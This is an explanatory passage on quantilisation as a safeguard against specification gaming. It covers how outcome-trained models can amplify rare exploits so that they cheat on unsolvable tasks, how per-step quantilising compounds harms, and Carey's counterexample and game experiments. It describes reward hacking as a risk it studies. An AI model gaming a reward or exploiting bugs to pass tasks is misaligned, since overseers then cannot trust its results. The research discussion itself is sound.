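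In the theory of outcome rewards, as the KL penalty shrinks, the optimal model approaches the reference model with its failures filtered out, which is a quantiliser whose $q$ equals the pass rate. If the reference model passes 2% of the time, hidden harms grow at most fiftyfold. But on a task that nobody can solve honestly, like those behind the attack on Hugging Face, the only way to pass may be an exploit that the reference model uses once in a million attempts. The filtered model would then cheat every time, while a 10% quantiliser would cheat at most once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise fail honestly.

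MIRI stresses that the guarantee depends heavily on the reference distribution. A tenfold increase in harm may be acceptable only if the original harm is small. If a developer quantilises an outcome-trained model that already exploits a bug 3.4% of the time, the bound allows exploits up to 34% of the time.

Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If an agent quantilises each step of a five-step plan separately at 10%, a particular harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. Similarly, best-of-4 selection at each of ten successive steps can make a particular solution about a million times as likely, which makes it equally effective at finding rare solutions whether they are correct or harmful. Quantilising the complete plan at 10% would keep the tenfold limit.

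Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee can also fail if the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of a caretaker's usual plans include a fire check, worth 100 points, and the other half block a fire exit, which loses 100 points, but the score counts neither. The average hidden effect is zero, so the guarantee would limit the expected loss to ten times zero, which is zero. Yet if the plans that block the exit score higher, a quantiliser may choose only those and lose 100 points each time. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating the reference distribution has any guarantee.

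Carey also tried quantilisers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers imitated the best-scoring human plays, and they beat the reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three games. Only the strictest quantiliser in the hopping game, which imitated the top 1%, did substantially better than imitating all the human plays. In the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse, including in video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the networks had only a sample of human plays and only approximated a true quantiliser. For pinball the sample was 380 games, so the top 10% was just 38.

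LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a contributor commenting on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Quantilising a single response from a language model requires no training. A program can draw 100 responses, score them and return one of the best ten at random, and the tenfold limit holds exactly. This takes ten times as many draws as best-of-10. Quantilising is much harder for an agent that acts over many hours, because it would have to predict how 100 complete plans would turn out to rank them before carrying one out.
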